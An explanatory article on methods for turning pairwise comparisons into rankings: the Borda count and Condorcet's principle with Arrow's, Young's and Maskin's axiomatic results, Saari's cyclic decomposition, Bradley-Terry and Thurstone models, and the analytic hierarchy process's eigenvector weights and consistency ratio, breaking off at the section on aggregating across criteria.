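# Borda counts, the analytic hierarchy process and TrueSkill: how pairwise judgements become a ranking

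## What does it mean to turn pairwise judgements into one ranking?

A pairwise comparison sets two options against each other, as when a voter prefers one of two candidates, a manager rates one of two projects higher, or one of two players wins a game. A ranking orders all the options from best to worst. People who need a ranking often collect pairwise comparisons because judges find it easier to compare two objects than to order a whole list, as Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*.

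Three well-known methods for turning comparisons into a ranking come from different fields. The Borda count, from voting theory, gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), from management science, computes numerical weights from a person's statements of how many times better one option is than another. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built for online games, estimates each player's skill from wins, losses and draws.

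The comparisons alone rarely settle the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. Voting theorists call the full list of rankings a profile. For each pair of candidates, the margin is the number of voters who prefer the first to the second minus the number who prefer the second to the first.

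| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 8 | 13 | −5 |
| A and C | 8 | 13 | −5 |
| A and D | 8 | 13 | −5 |
| B and C | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| B and D | 21 | 0 | +21 |
| C and D | 14 | 7 | +7 |

C beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who thought such a candidate should win the election. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda thought the size of each victory should matter too. B loses to C by a single vote but beats D unanimously, and over its three contests B collects 44 votes to C's 38. Ranking by majorities gives C, B, D, A, while ranking by total votes gives B, C, A, D, so both first and last place change. Some theorists still side with Condorcet and others with Borda.

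Sometimes the majorities don't produce a ranking, even though each voter has a coherent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example in which one voter ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the votes are held one after another, with the winner of the first meeting the remaining option, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. C wins if A meets B first, A wins if B meets C first, and B wins if A meets C first.

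The problem can arise without voters. Saari (2021), in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons*, imagines a firm choosing a site for a plant. Boston ranks ahead of Chicago, and Chicago ahead of Atlanta, on taxes and available land, but the firm compares Atlanta with Boston on ease of parking, and Atlanta wins. Each comparison may be excellent for its own purpose, but together the three form a cycle.

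### Three kinds of input

The Borda count starts from voters' rankings. We can count the pairwise tallies from these rankings, but different sets of rankings can produce the same tallies. For example, two voters who rank A, B, C and C, B, A produce a tie in every pair. So do two voters who rank B, A, C and C, A, B, even though both voters put B second in the first case and A second in the other.

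Margins also do not behave like distances. In a 33-voter profile of Saari's, with the options relabelled X, Y and Z, Y beats X by 1 vote, X beats Z by 17, and Y beats Z by 3. If margins measured distance along a line, Y would beat Z by 18.

AHP starts with one judge's estimates of ratios, such as that A is three times as good as B and B is twice as good as C. The judge enters these numbers in a table called a comparison matrix. The entry in row A, column B is 3, and the entry in row B, column A is 1/3. Consistent ratios multiply, so the judge should also say that A is six times as good as C. A judge who answers "four times" contradicts the earlier answers about the sizes of the gaps but doesn't create a cycle, because A still comes first and C last.

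TrueSkill works from the results of contests, in which the same pair can meet twice and produce different winners. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, notes that underdogs sometimes win. One result is therefore weak evidence about which player is better, and a ranking method needs some model of chance to estimate how weak.

These inputs serve different purposes. A group of voters with different tastes may have no correct ranking, so the task is to combine their preferences fairly. Chess players plausibly do differ in skill, and the task is to estimate that hidden quantity from noisy results. The three-voter cycle is a real fact about the group's preferences, and asking more carefully won't remove it. The same cycle would be unremarkable in the results of nine games, three for each pair of players. Each player would have won three games out of six,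 so the sensible estimate would be that all three are equally good.

Elections can serve either purpose. Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem: if voters judge a matter of fact independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The theorem applies only if the question has an answer that doesn't depend on what the voters want. AHP falls somewhere in between. With a single judge, there are no rival preferences to combine, but the weights describe that judge's opinion, and no outside fact would show them to be wrong.

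The methods also differ in whether they output an order or scores. An order records only who is ahead of whom. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* that scores can also show that an option is far better than one rival and only slightly better than another. Sorting scores gives an order, from which the scores can't be recovered. Scores that come only from comparisons have no natural zero. Cattelan gives the example of two people who answer every comparison identically, though one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

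### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn any set of individual rankings into one social ranking. The social ranking may contain ties but never a cycle. Arrow put four conditions on the procedure:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it gives a result for every possible profile.
- **Pareto:** if every individual strictly prefers x to y, the social order puts x above y.
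- **No dictator:** there is no individual whose strict preferences the social order follows in every profile.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** the social order of x and y depends only on how individuals order x and y.

With three or more options, no procedure satisfies all four. Majority voting on each pair satisfies IIA, because the result for x and y depends only on the votes between them, but it can produce cycles. Most voting rules in use violate IIA instead.

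Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, illustrates the failure with a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25 per cent Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35 per cent Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Under plurality rule, where the most first places win, Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25 per cent who put Rubio first move him to last and leave Kasich above Trump, Kasich wins with 60 per cent, even though no voter has changed their mind about Kasich and Trump.

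The Borda count also violates IIA. In another of Maskin's examples, 45 per cent of voters rank x over z over y and 55 per cent rank y over x over z, and the Borda count puts x first. If the first group moves z from the middle to the bottom, y overtakes x, even though no voter has changed how they rank x against y.

How worrying the theorem is depends mostly on IIA, the least secure of its four conditions. A rule that satisfies IIA prevents spoilers such as Rubio in the first example. But Maskin argues that a voter who ranks z between x and y probably sees a bigger gap between x and y than a voter who ranks them next to each other, and IIA forces a procedure to ignore that information. Saari goes further and proves that IIA amounts to deciding each pair separately. On that reading, Arrow showed that separate decisions about pairs need not combine into a consistent ranking. The popular summary,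 that no voting method is fair, is much stronger than what Arrow proved.

Arrow's theorem covers procedures that combine several people's rankings into one, including the Borda count. Procedures that use more information than rankings can avoid the impossibility. If voters grade the options, say from "excellent" to "poor", ordering the options by their median grade meets suitably restated versions of all Arrow's conditions, at least with an odd number of voters. This depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by the grades. If their thresholds differ widely, a similar impossibility result applies. The economist Amartya Sen showed that numerical utilities help only if they can be compared between people.

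Arrow's theorem applies to a profile of rankings, one from each voter. It does not apply to TrueSkill, whose data are the results of games, and it does not apply directly to AHP, which uses a single judge's ratios. A similar problem can arise when someone ranks the options separately on several criteria and then merges the rankings, with the criteria in the place of voters.

### Two models of an uncertain comparison

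To estimate a hidden score from contests, one has to say how scores produce results. Two models dominate. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d, the difference between the two scores, is ln a − ln b. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 with probability 3/4, and the score difference is about 1.10. Newman scales the strengths so that their geometric mean is 1, which gives each number a plain meaning: it is the odds of beating an average player.

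Odds in this model multiply along a chain. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A is a 6-to-1 favourite over C and should win about 86 per cent of their games. I. J. Good derived the whole model from this property in 1955, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The ratios given by a perfectly consistent AHP judge multiply in the same way. Because odds multiply, the model cannot represent a genuine cycle, in which each of three players has a style that usually beats one opponent and loses to the other, so any cycle in the results counts as luck.

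Fitting the model usually means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With those strengths, each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number. In the nine-game cycle above, each player won three games, which is what equal strengths predict, so the fitted model returns a three-way tie.

The other model comes from psychology. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one person, shown the same two handwriting samples on different occasions, will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that the perceived quality of each sample varies from occasion to occasion in a normal distribution around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample seems better at the moment. In the simplest version every option has the same standard deviation σ and the fluctuations are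 independent. The difference between two perceived values then has standard deviation √2σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((score of A − score of B) / (√2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Cattelan works through a study that asked 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics to compare six foreign universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester. London beat Paris by 186 to 91, with 26 students undecided. Cattelan split the undecided evenly, chose units so that √2σ equals 1, and fixed Stockholm's score at zero. The estimated scores were then 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris. The model's probability that a student prefers London to Paris is Φ(0.982 − 0.561) = 0.66. The direct count, with the undecided split, also gives 0.66.

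Further down the list, the model and the direct count give different orders. More students preferred St. Gallen to Barcelona (144) than the reverse (134), but the fitted scores put Barcelona ahead by 0.333 to 0.325 because it had done better than St. Gallen against Milan and Stockholm. The gap is far too small to count as a finding about the two universities, but the reversal shows that the order such a model estimates for two options depends on how each did against the rest. IIA forbids this in an election, but if all six universities lie on one common scale, the other comparisons are evidence about these two and ignoring them would waste information.

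If they don't, the argument weakens. Thurstone thought it was safe to pool many judges' answers if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about the things they were judging. A group of students in which some want a big city and others want mountains may be split in this way.

The choice between Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model matters less. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually fit very similarly. They also explain that Thurstone's model, with its normal distribution, follows if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, while the Bradley–Terry model follows if it is the strongest of them.

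### A short history

The voting side is older. Ramon Llull proposed a version of the Borda count in the thirteenth century, and Nicholas of Cusa recommended it for electing Holy Roman Emperors in the fifteenth. Borda's own paper appeared in 1781 and Condorcet's treatise in 1785. The statistical side began in the late 1920s, when Thurstone was scaling handwriting and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, working on chess tournaments, wrote down what is now called the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, a year after Arrow's theorem, and Arpad Elo later built the standard chess ratings on closely related ideas. Thomas Saaty developed AHP in the 1970s. In *TrueSkill(TM)*, Herbrich and Graepel (2006) presented TrueSkill as a generalisation of Elo's system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Researchers still study Zermelo's procedure for computing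 the strengths. Newman found a rearrangement that runs over a hundred times faster on some data, and *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) examines the family of procedures that includes both.

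## How does a Borda count rank options, and what justifies it?

In a Borda count each voter ranks all the options, and an option earns one point for every option placed below it on the ballot. With three options, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place nothing. The option with the most points comes first. Some authors count from 3 down to 1 instead, which gives every option one extra point per voter and leaves the order unchanged.

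The 33-voter profile from Saari, whose margins appeared above, consists of these ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | X, Y, Z |
| 9 | X, Z, Y |
| 1 | Z, X, Y |
| 5 | Z, Y, X |
| 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 10 | Y, X, Z |

X has 15 first places and 11 second places, for 41 points. Y has 12 and 11, for 35 points, and Z has 6 and 11, for 23. The Borda order is X, Y, Z.

We can get the same scores without looking at positions at all. A ballot with X on top contains one vote for X over Y and one for X over Z, so an option's points are just the pairwise votes it wins. X gets 16 votes against Y and 25 against Z, which again makes 41. We can also add up margins. X loses to Y by 1 and beats Z by 17, for a total of 16. Y's total is 1 + 3 = 4, and Z's is −17 − 3 = −20. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, give the conversion for n voters and m options:

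sum of margins = 2 × points − n(m − 1).

For X this is 82 − 66 = 16. The conversion is the same for every option, so the order can't change. The margin totals add up to zero, because every vote won by one option is lost by another. An option with a positive total is therefore above average.

The version with margins also works when nobody knows who made each judgement. Barberà and Bossert (2021), in *Opinion Aggregation*, study such judgements, each of the form "this is better than that", which might come from voters, football results or one person's repeated choices. They argue that Borda should be extended to such data by scoring each option on its wins minus its losses. Counting only wins would favour options that came up more often.

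Y beats X by 17 votes to 16 and Z by 18 to 15, so Y is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count still puts X first. According to Barberà and Bossert, Borda justified his method on the grounds that every step down a ballot marks the same difference in merit. A ballot gives no evidence for this. Later defenders have mostly listed properties that a good rule should have and proved that only the Borda count has them all.

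### Young's four axioms

The economist Peyton Young published the best-known proof of this kind in 1974. It concerns choosing a winner, or several winners if there is a tie. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) sets out the four axioms.

*Neutrality* requires that swapping the options' names on every ballot also swaps them in the result. This excludes a rule that favours the status quo. *Faithfulness* requires that when there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins. This excludes a reversed Borda count, in which the lowest score wins, and a rule that always declares a tie.

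*Cancellation* requires all the options to tie whenever every pairwise vote is a tie. Plurality rule violates this requirement. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, each pair ties at one vote each, but plurality elects A and C and leaves out B. With three options, any points scale fails on these two ballots unless second place is worth exactly halfway between first and last. Cancellation also rules out electing B alone, though one could object that B is a sensible compromise and ought to win.

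*Reinforcement*, which Merlin calls consistency, concerns two separate groups of voters. If the rule gives the groups one or more winners in common, then those common winners, and no others, must win when the groups vote together. This is the axiom that supporters of Condorcet have to reject, and Saari's profile shows why. Split the 33 voters into a group of 18 and a group of 15:

| Ranking | Group of 18 | Group of 15 |
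| --- | --- | --- |
| X, Y, Z | 6 | 0 |
| X, Z, Y | 4 | 5 |
| Z, X, Y | 1 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | 0 | 5 |
| Y, Z, X | 2 | 0 |
| Y, X, Z | 5 | 5 |

Among the 18 voters, X beats Y by 11 to 7 and Z by 15 to 3, so a Condorcet supporter would elect X. Among the 15, Y beats X, X beats Z and Z beats Y, each by 10 to 5. The three options are in the same position, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must declare a three-way tie. X is then the only option that wins in both groups, so reinforcement requires X to win among all 33 voters, but the Condorcet winner among them is Y.

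Goto and Nakada credit Young and Arthur Levenglick with proving that no voting rule can satisfy reinforcement and also elect every Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick also found a way to avoid this conflict, in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977). Kemeny's rule selects the whole ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs, and it puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. As Merlin explains, it satisfies reinforcement if we apply the axiom to the rankings it selects instead of to the winners. For the group of 18 it selects X, Y, Z. For the group of 15 it selects three tied rankings, none of which is X, Y, Z. Because the groups have no selected ranking in common, reinforcement doesn't restrict the combined result. How strongly the axiom counts against Condorcet's principle therefore depends on whether we think an election should pick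 a winner or a ranking.

### Judges who contradict themselves

Young's theorem assumes that each voter ranks the options, but someone who compares options two at a time may well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, allow such cycles and have each judge name a winner for every pair. They prove that ranking options by their total number of pairwise wins is the only method that satisfies neutrality, cancellation, reinforcement (now applied to the order of each pair of options) and an axiom they call monotonicity.

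Monotonicity replaces faithfulness, because a judge whose answers form a cycle has no ranking for the result to match. Suppose a is tied with b or ahead of it, and one judge who preferred c to a now prefers a to c. Monotonicity requires a to finish strictly ahead of b. This comes close to denying IIA, since a comparison between a and c must be able to affect the order of a and b, so anyone who favours IIA has reason to object to the axiom.

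Their proof also combines cancellation and reinforcement to show that the order depends only on the margins, not on who made which judgements. If two sets of judgements have identical margins, reversing every judgement in one set and pooling the two makes every pair tie, so by cancellation all the options tie. If the original sets had produced different orders, reinforcement would have required some option to come out strictly ahead in the pool, so the two orders must be the same.

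Nitzan and Rubinstein point out that their problem is the same as ranking players in a tournament of several rounds, where everyone meets everyone else once per round. Each judge corresponds to a round, and the method ranks players by their total victories. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, survey more than forty axiomatic results. In one of them, Thierry Marchant shows that neutrality, reinforcement, cancellation and faithfulness also lead to a form of the Borda count when judges state a degree of preference between 0 and 1.

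### Maskin's theorem

Reinforcement is a strong condition because, together with neutrality and equal treatment of voters, it excludes almost every rule except those that award points by place. Maskin wanted to single out the Borda count with weaker conditions, and began with Arrow's IIA, which the Borda count violates.

In the earlier example, 45 of every 100 voters rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, x gets 245 points, y gets 210 and z gets 145. When the 45 voters move z to the bottom, x stays at 245, z falls to 100 and y overtakes x with 255.

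Maskin's defence, that z's position is evidence of how strongly the 45 voters prefer x to y, requires an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the options. Formally, a voter's utilities for x, y and z are exchangeable, meaning that they come from some unknown joint distribution that stays the same when the options' names are swapped. Suppose the voter's three utilities are 10, 7 and 0. The gap between x and y is 10 if z is in the middle, 3 if z is at the bottom and 7 if z is at the top. For any three distinct values, the gap is widest when z lies between x and y. Exchangeability means that z's position doesn't change which sets of values are likely, so the expected gap is also largest when z is in between.

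The observer can infer nothing more than this from the rankings, including whether the gap tends to be larger when z is above both options or below both. Maskin therefore relaxes IIA at only one point. *Modified IIA* requires two profiles to give the same social order of x and y if each voter ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, with the same number of options between them.

The Borda count satisfies this condition. A voter with k options between x and y gives the higher of the two k + 1 more points than the lower, so if none of these numbers change, the difference between the totals can't change either. Plurality rule violates the condition in the example with Trump, Kasich and Rubio, where the winner changed from Trump to Kasich even though the voters who moved Rubio from first to last never had him between the other two. Runoffs fail in a similar way. Suppose 40 per cent of voters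 rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 25 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Kasich misses the runoff and Trump beats Rubio. If the 35 per cent move Rubio to last place, Kasich wins outright with 60 per cent.

Maskin concludes that modified IIA is strong enough to prevent spoilers. This holds when the list of candidates is fixed and a candidate who doesn't run counts as ranked last by every voter. A new candidate whom some voters rank between x and y can still change which of the two finishes higher.

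By the theorem, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all seven of the following conditions. All seven are needed, because for each one Maskin gives a rule other than the Borda count that satisfies the remaining six.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted domain | A ranking for every profile | Majority rule, because of cycles |
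| Modified IIA | As above | Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places |
| Anonymity | Equal treatment of voters | A Borda count in which some voters weigh more |
| Neutrality | Equal treatment of options | A Borda count with bonus points for one option |
| Positive responsiveness | If x rises against y on some ballots, x doesn't fall against y socially, and a tie breaks in favour of x | Declaring everything tied |
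| Ranking consistency | If separate groups all produce the same strict ranking, its top option also wins overall | A formula for three options by Gabriel Gendler |
| Continuity | No jump from x ahead of y to y ahead of x without passing through a tie | A Borda count with certain ties broken |

Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's reinforcement, and Maskin knows of no rule in practical use that fails it. Nearly all voting rules also satisfy Maskin's other conditions, apart from modified IIA.

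A special case shows where the equal steps come from. Suppose a third of the voters rank x, y, z, a third rank y, z, x, and a third rank z, x, y. Then x and y must tie, because if x ranked ahead of y, the symmetry of the ballots would also put y ahead of z and z ahead of x, which no ranking allows. Since x stands directly above y on both the x, y, z ballots and the z, x, y ballots, modified IIA makes these two kinds interchangeable. So x and y tie whenever the two kinds together make up two thirds of the total and the rest are y, z, x ballots. By positive responsiveness, x beats y if their share is more than two thirds and loses if it is less. On the y, z, x ballots, y stands two places above x, so two voters who put x one place above y balance one voter who puts y two places above x. Borda's equal steps give the same balance, but this argument derives it without assuming a scale or comparing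 one voter's feelings with another's.

Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters and leaves the case of finite electorates open. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) settles that case for four or more options, showing that unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition are enough to single out the Borda count, without ranking consistency. For three options, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy modified IIA and other sensible requirements but are far from the Borda count.

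Exchangeability is the weakest assumption in this argument. It suits people who are writing an electoral law before they know what the options will be, but it suits them less once they know. If everybody can see that z is almost a copy of x, finding z between x and y on a ballot is almost no evidence of how far apart the voter places x and y. The argument also shows only that a rule *may* respond to the number of options in between. The other conditions determine how much each of those options counts. The theorem challenges supporters of Condorcet only because majority preferences can form cycles. Majority rule on its own satisfies every condition except that it sometimes gives no ranking. Any extension that ranks the options in a cycle must violate one of the other conditions, usually modified IIA.

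### The transitive part and the cyclic part

Real margins rarely add up like distances along a line, as the 33-voter profile showed. But Saari proves that any set of margins can be split in exactly one way into a part that does add up like this and a remainder made up entirely of cycles.

Dividing each option's sum of margins by the number of options gives its position on the line. In the 33-voter profile, X is at 16/3, Y at 4/3 and Z at −20/3. The distances between these positions are the additive part of the margins, which Saari calls strongly transitive, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

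| Pair | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X over Y | −1 | +4 | −5 |
| X over Z | +17 | +12 | +5 |
| Y over Z | +3 | +8 | −5 |

In the cyclic part, Y beats X, X beats Z and Z beats Y, each by 5. Every option gains 5 in one comparison and loses 5 in another, so the cyclic part adds nothing to any option's Borda score. The Borda order depends only on the transitive part, where X leads Y by 4. Majority voting uses the full margins, which add the two parts together, so Y beats X by 1.

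With three options, Saari shows that the Borda and Condorcet winners can differ only if the size of the cycle is within a certain range. Here the size is 5, and it must be above 4 for Y to overtake X and below 8 for Y to still beat Z. More generally, if the margins have no cyclic part, the Borda order and the majority order are the same, so every disagreement between Borda and Condorcet comes from cycles. Saari also proves that any linear method of removing the cyclic part gives the Borda ranking. The cyclic part has more dimensions as the number of options grows. Ten options have 45 margins, of which the transitive part accounts for 9 independent dimensions and the cyclic part for the other 36.

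The 18 voters from before produce the transitive part, with margins of 4, 12 and 8, and the other 15 produce the cyclic part. Five of the 15 rank each option first, five rank it second and five rank it last. Saari thinks that such a group favours no option and that adding it to the 18 should therefore make no difference, but under majority voting it changes the winner from X to Y. Saari calls the cyclic part noise, an error term and, at one point, a virus.

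### Risse's objection and the case for Condorcet

Nobody disputes the algebra behind the split, but the philosopher Mathias Risse objects to calling one part of it noise. In *Why the Count de Borda Cannot Beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, Risse (2005) challenges this step in an earlier version of Saari's argument, asking in what sense the cyclic voters cancel out.

Everyone can agree that two voters with opposite rankings, such as X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X, cancel out. Removing them takes one vote from each side of every pairwise contest. Removing the 15 cyclic voters takes ten votes from Y and five from X in the contest between those two, so someone who thinks elections should settle disagreements about pairs has no reason to regard the removal as neutral. The 15 ballots are balanced in how often each option appears in each place, but not in their pairwise votes. Choosing which kind of balance matters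 first requires a view about what the vote is for, which is what Borda and Condorcet disagree about.

Risse also defends a stronger version of Condorcet's idea than bare majority rule, one that still works when majority preferences cycle. This method counts the pairwise votes that agree with each possible ranking and chooses the ranking with the most. It selects the same rankings as Kemeny's rule. Of the 99 pairwise votes in Saari's profile, 60 agree with Y, X, Z and 59 with X, Y, Z, so Y wins narrowly.

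The most direct argument for electing Y is that 17 of the 33 voters prefer Y to X. If X takes office, those 17 could vote to replace X with Y, and no such majority exists against Y. Another argument, based on accuracy, builds on Condorcet's jury theorem. If one ranking is correct, and each pairwise judgement is independently right with the same probability, somewhat above one half, then the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes is the most likely to be correct.

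The Borda count can be defended against this because, as Risse notes, the *single option* most likely to be the best is the Borda winner if the voters are only slightly better than chance. In the 33-voter profile, if all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, X is more likely than Y to be the best option as long as each judgement has less than about a 58 per cent chance of being right. Above that, Y is more likely. So even people who agree that the vote is a search for the truth may need to know how accurate the voters are before they can choose a rule.

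Saari also argues that pairwise tallies discard the fact that voters are rational. Three voters who rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produce the same pairwise tallies as a group in which one voter ranks A, B, C, one ranks C, B, A, and one prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Saari concludes that majority voting produces cycles because it caters to irrational voters who don't exist. Risse replies that voters who submit rankings plainly aren't irrational in this way, and that the Borda count can't be used for voters without rankings anyway. Nitzan and Rubinstein's theorem shows that the last point is wrong. But it also weakens Saari's argument, because the Borda count depends on the same pairwise tallies and so produces a tie for both groups.

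Risse concludes that Borda's and Condorcet's methods are both reasonable and that neither side has an argument the other must accept. Saari replied in *Which is better* (2006) and was still calling the cyclic part an error in 2021. Risse seems to have the better case on this point. Saari shows exactly where the two rules differ, but this supports Borda only if you already agree that a balanced cycle is a tie.

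### What a Condorcet winner can count on

The disagreement has limits, because a Condorcet winner never comes last in a Borda count. It has a positive margin against every other option, so its sum of margins is positive. These sums average zero across all the options, so a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser, which loses to every other option, always scores below average and never comes first.

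Merlin notes that this guarantee still allows a Condorcet winner to finish next to last and a Condorcet loser to finish as high as second, although the winner always ranks above the loser. But the Borda count is the only rule that awards points by place and never elects a Condorcet loser. Merlin credits the proof to John Smith, and to Peter Fishburn with William Gehrlein. In the 21-voter example at the start, plurality rule elects A, the Condorcet loser, with eight first places, while the Borda count puts A third.

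A Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above average, so we can also build a Condorcet method from Borda scores. Nanson's rule, from 1882, removes every option whose score is average or below, recalculates the scores among those that remain, and repeats. A Condorcet winner survives every round. Baldwin's rule, from 1926, removes only the lowest scorer each time. Goto and Nakada report that the University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have used these rules. In 1958, Duncan Black proposed a simpler rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the Borda winner.

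In Saari's profile, Nanson's rule removes Z, and Y then beats X by 17 to 16. But the rule violates reinforcement, because it elects X among the 18 voters and declares a three-way tie among the 15, yet elects Y when the two groups vote together.

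## How does the analytic hierarchy process rank options, and do its weights respect the judgements?

A Borda count measures how strongly a voter prefers one option to another only by how many options the voter ranks between them. In the analytic hierarchy process, a judge states the strength directly, as a ratio, on one criterion at a time. The process then turns these ratios into weights called priorities.

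### The hierarchy, the scale and the matrix

The judge first breaks the decision into levels, with the goal at the top, the criteria below it and the options at the bottom. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987) describes a son's choice between five universities, based on location, ambience, reputation and academics. Bigger decisions can have more levels. A model of the Finnish parliament's choice of power plant divided three main criteria into nine subcriteria, such as cheap electricity and foreign trade.

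The judge then compares the criteria in pairs by their importance to the goal, and the options in pairs on each criterion. The answers can be numbers, or words that stand for numbers:

| Answer | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 1 |
| Moderately more | 3 |
| Strongly more | 5 |
| Very strongly more | 7 |
| Extremely more | 9 |

The even numbers are for answers in between. Thomas Saaty, who invented the method, defends the whole-number scale in *On the Measurement of Intangibles* (2013) with a law from psychophysics. A stimulus has to grow by a fixed proportion before people notice the change, so sensation rises in equal steps (1, 2, 3 and so on). This is an argument for equal steps, but it doesn't show that somebody who says "moderately better" means "three times as good".

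These were the son's judgements about the criteria:

| | Location | Ambience | Reputation | Academics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 1 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Ambience | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reputation | 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Academics | 5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The judge makes only the n(n − 1)/2 comparisons on one side of the diagonal (six here), and their reciprocals fill the other side. The son's answers are slightly inconsistent. He said ambience is twice as important as reputation, and reputation is as important as academics, so ambience should be twice as important as academics, but he said three times.

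### From the matrix to the weights

Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, explains the eigenvector method with stones of known weight. If the stones weigh w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the entry in row i, column j of the comparison matrix is wᵢ/wⱼ. Multiply each entry in row i by the weight of that column's stone, and every product is wᵢ. The row therefore adds up to n times wᵢ. In matrix notation,

A w = n w.

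An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix scales without changing its direction, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The true weights are therefore an eigenvector of a consistent matrix, with eigenvalue n. All the other eigenvalues are zero, so finding the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue recovers the true ratios exactly.

Real judgements are rarely consistent. Saaty's proposal is to solve the same kind of equation anyway,

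A w = λmax w,

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue, and to scale w so that its entries add up to one. A theorem by Oskar Perron guarantees that a matrix of positive numbers has exactly one such solution with positive entries.

Suppose a judge says that A is 3 times as good as B and 5 times as good as C, and that B is twice as good as C. Consistency would require A to be 6 times as good as C. The priorities are about 0.648 for A, 0.230 for B and 0.122 for C, and λmax is about 3.004.

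We can check this by treating each judgement as an estimate. If A is 3 times as good as B, and B has priority 0.230, then A should have 0.689. The comparison with C gives 5 × 0.122 = 0.610, and A's comparison with itself gives 0.648. These average 0.649, which is A's priority multiplied by λmax/3. The average estimates for B and C are also their priorities multiplied by λmax/3. In a consistent matrix, the estimates of each option's priority would all agree and this factor would be 1.

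The priorities imply that A is 2.82 times as good as B and 5.31 times as good as C, and that B is 1.88 times as good as C. Each ratio differs from the judge's by about 6 per cent, because with three options the method spreads the inconsistency evenly over the three judgements.

### How much inconsistency is acceptable?

The largest eigenvalue is never below n, and it equals n only if the matrix is consistent. Saaty's consistency index is

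CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1).

Saaty judges whether an index is large by comparing it with the average index of matrices filled at random from the scale of 1/9 to 9. R. W. Saaty gives this average as 0.58 for three options, 0.90 for four and 1.12 for five. The consistency ratio is the matrix's index divided by the random average. In our example it is 0.0018/0.58, or about 0.003.

Saaty usually advises accepting a consistency ratio of up to about 0.10, or 0.05 for three options and 0.09 for four. Even the 0.05 limit allows considerable inconsistency. If A is judged 3 times as good as B and B twice as good as C, the consistent answer for A against C is 6, but any answer from 3 to 9 passes.

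The argument for the 0.10 limit is that inconsistency should matter, but only about a tenth as much as consistency. A much lower limit would leave no room for new knowledge that changes a person's preferences. This is a reason to tolerate some inconsistency, but it isn't evidence that the weights become unreliable at 0.10. Saaty calls the limit a rule of thumb.

If the consistency ratio is too high, Saaty looks for the judgement that differs most from the ratio of the corresponding weights, calculates the value that would best fit the other answers, and asks the judge to consider moving towards it. If the judge won't change any answer, Saaty advises postponing the decision. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, warn that people may give in to pressure from the software. They also cite experiments in which people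 preferred the priorities from their own inconsistent answers to those from an automatically corrected matrix.

### Adding up across the criteria

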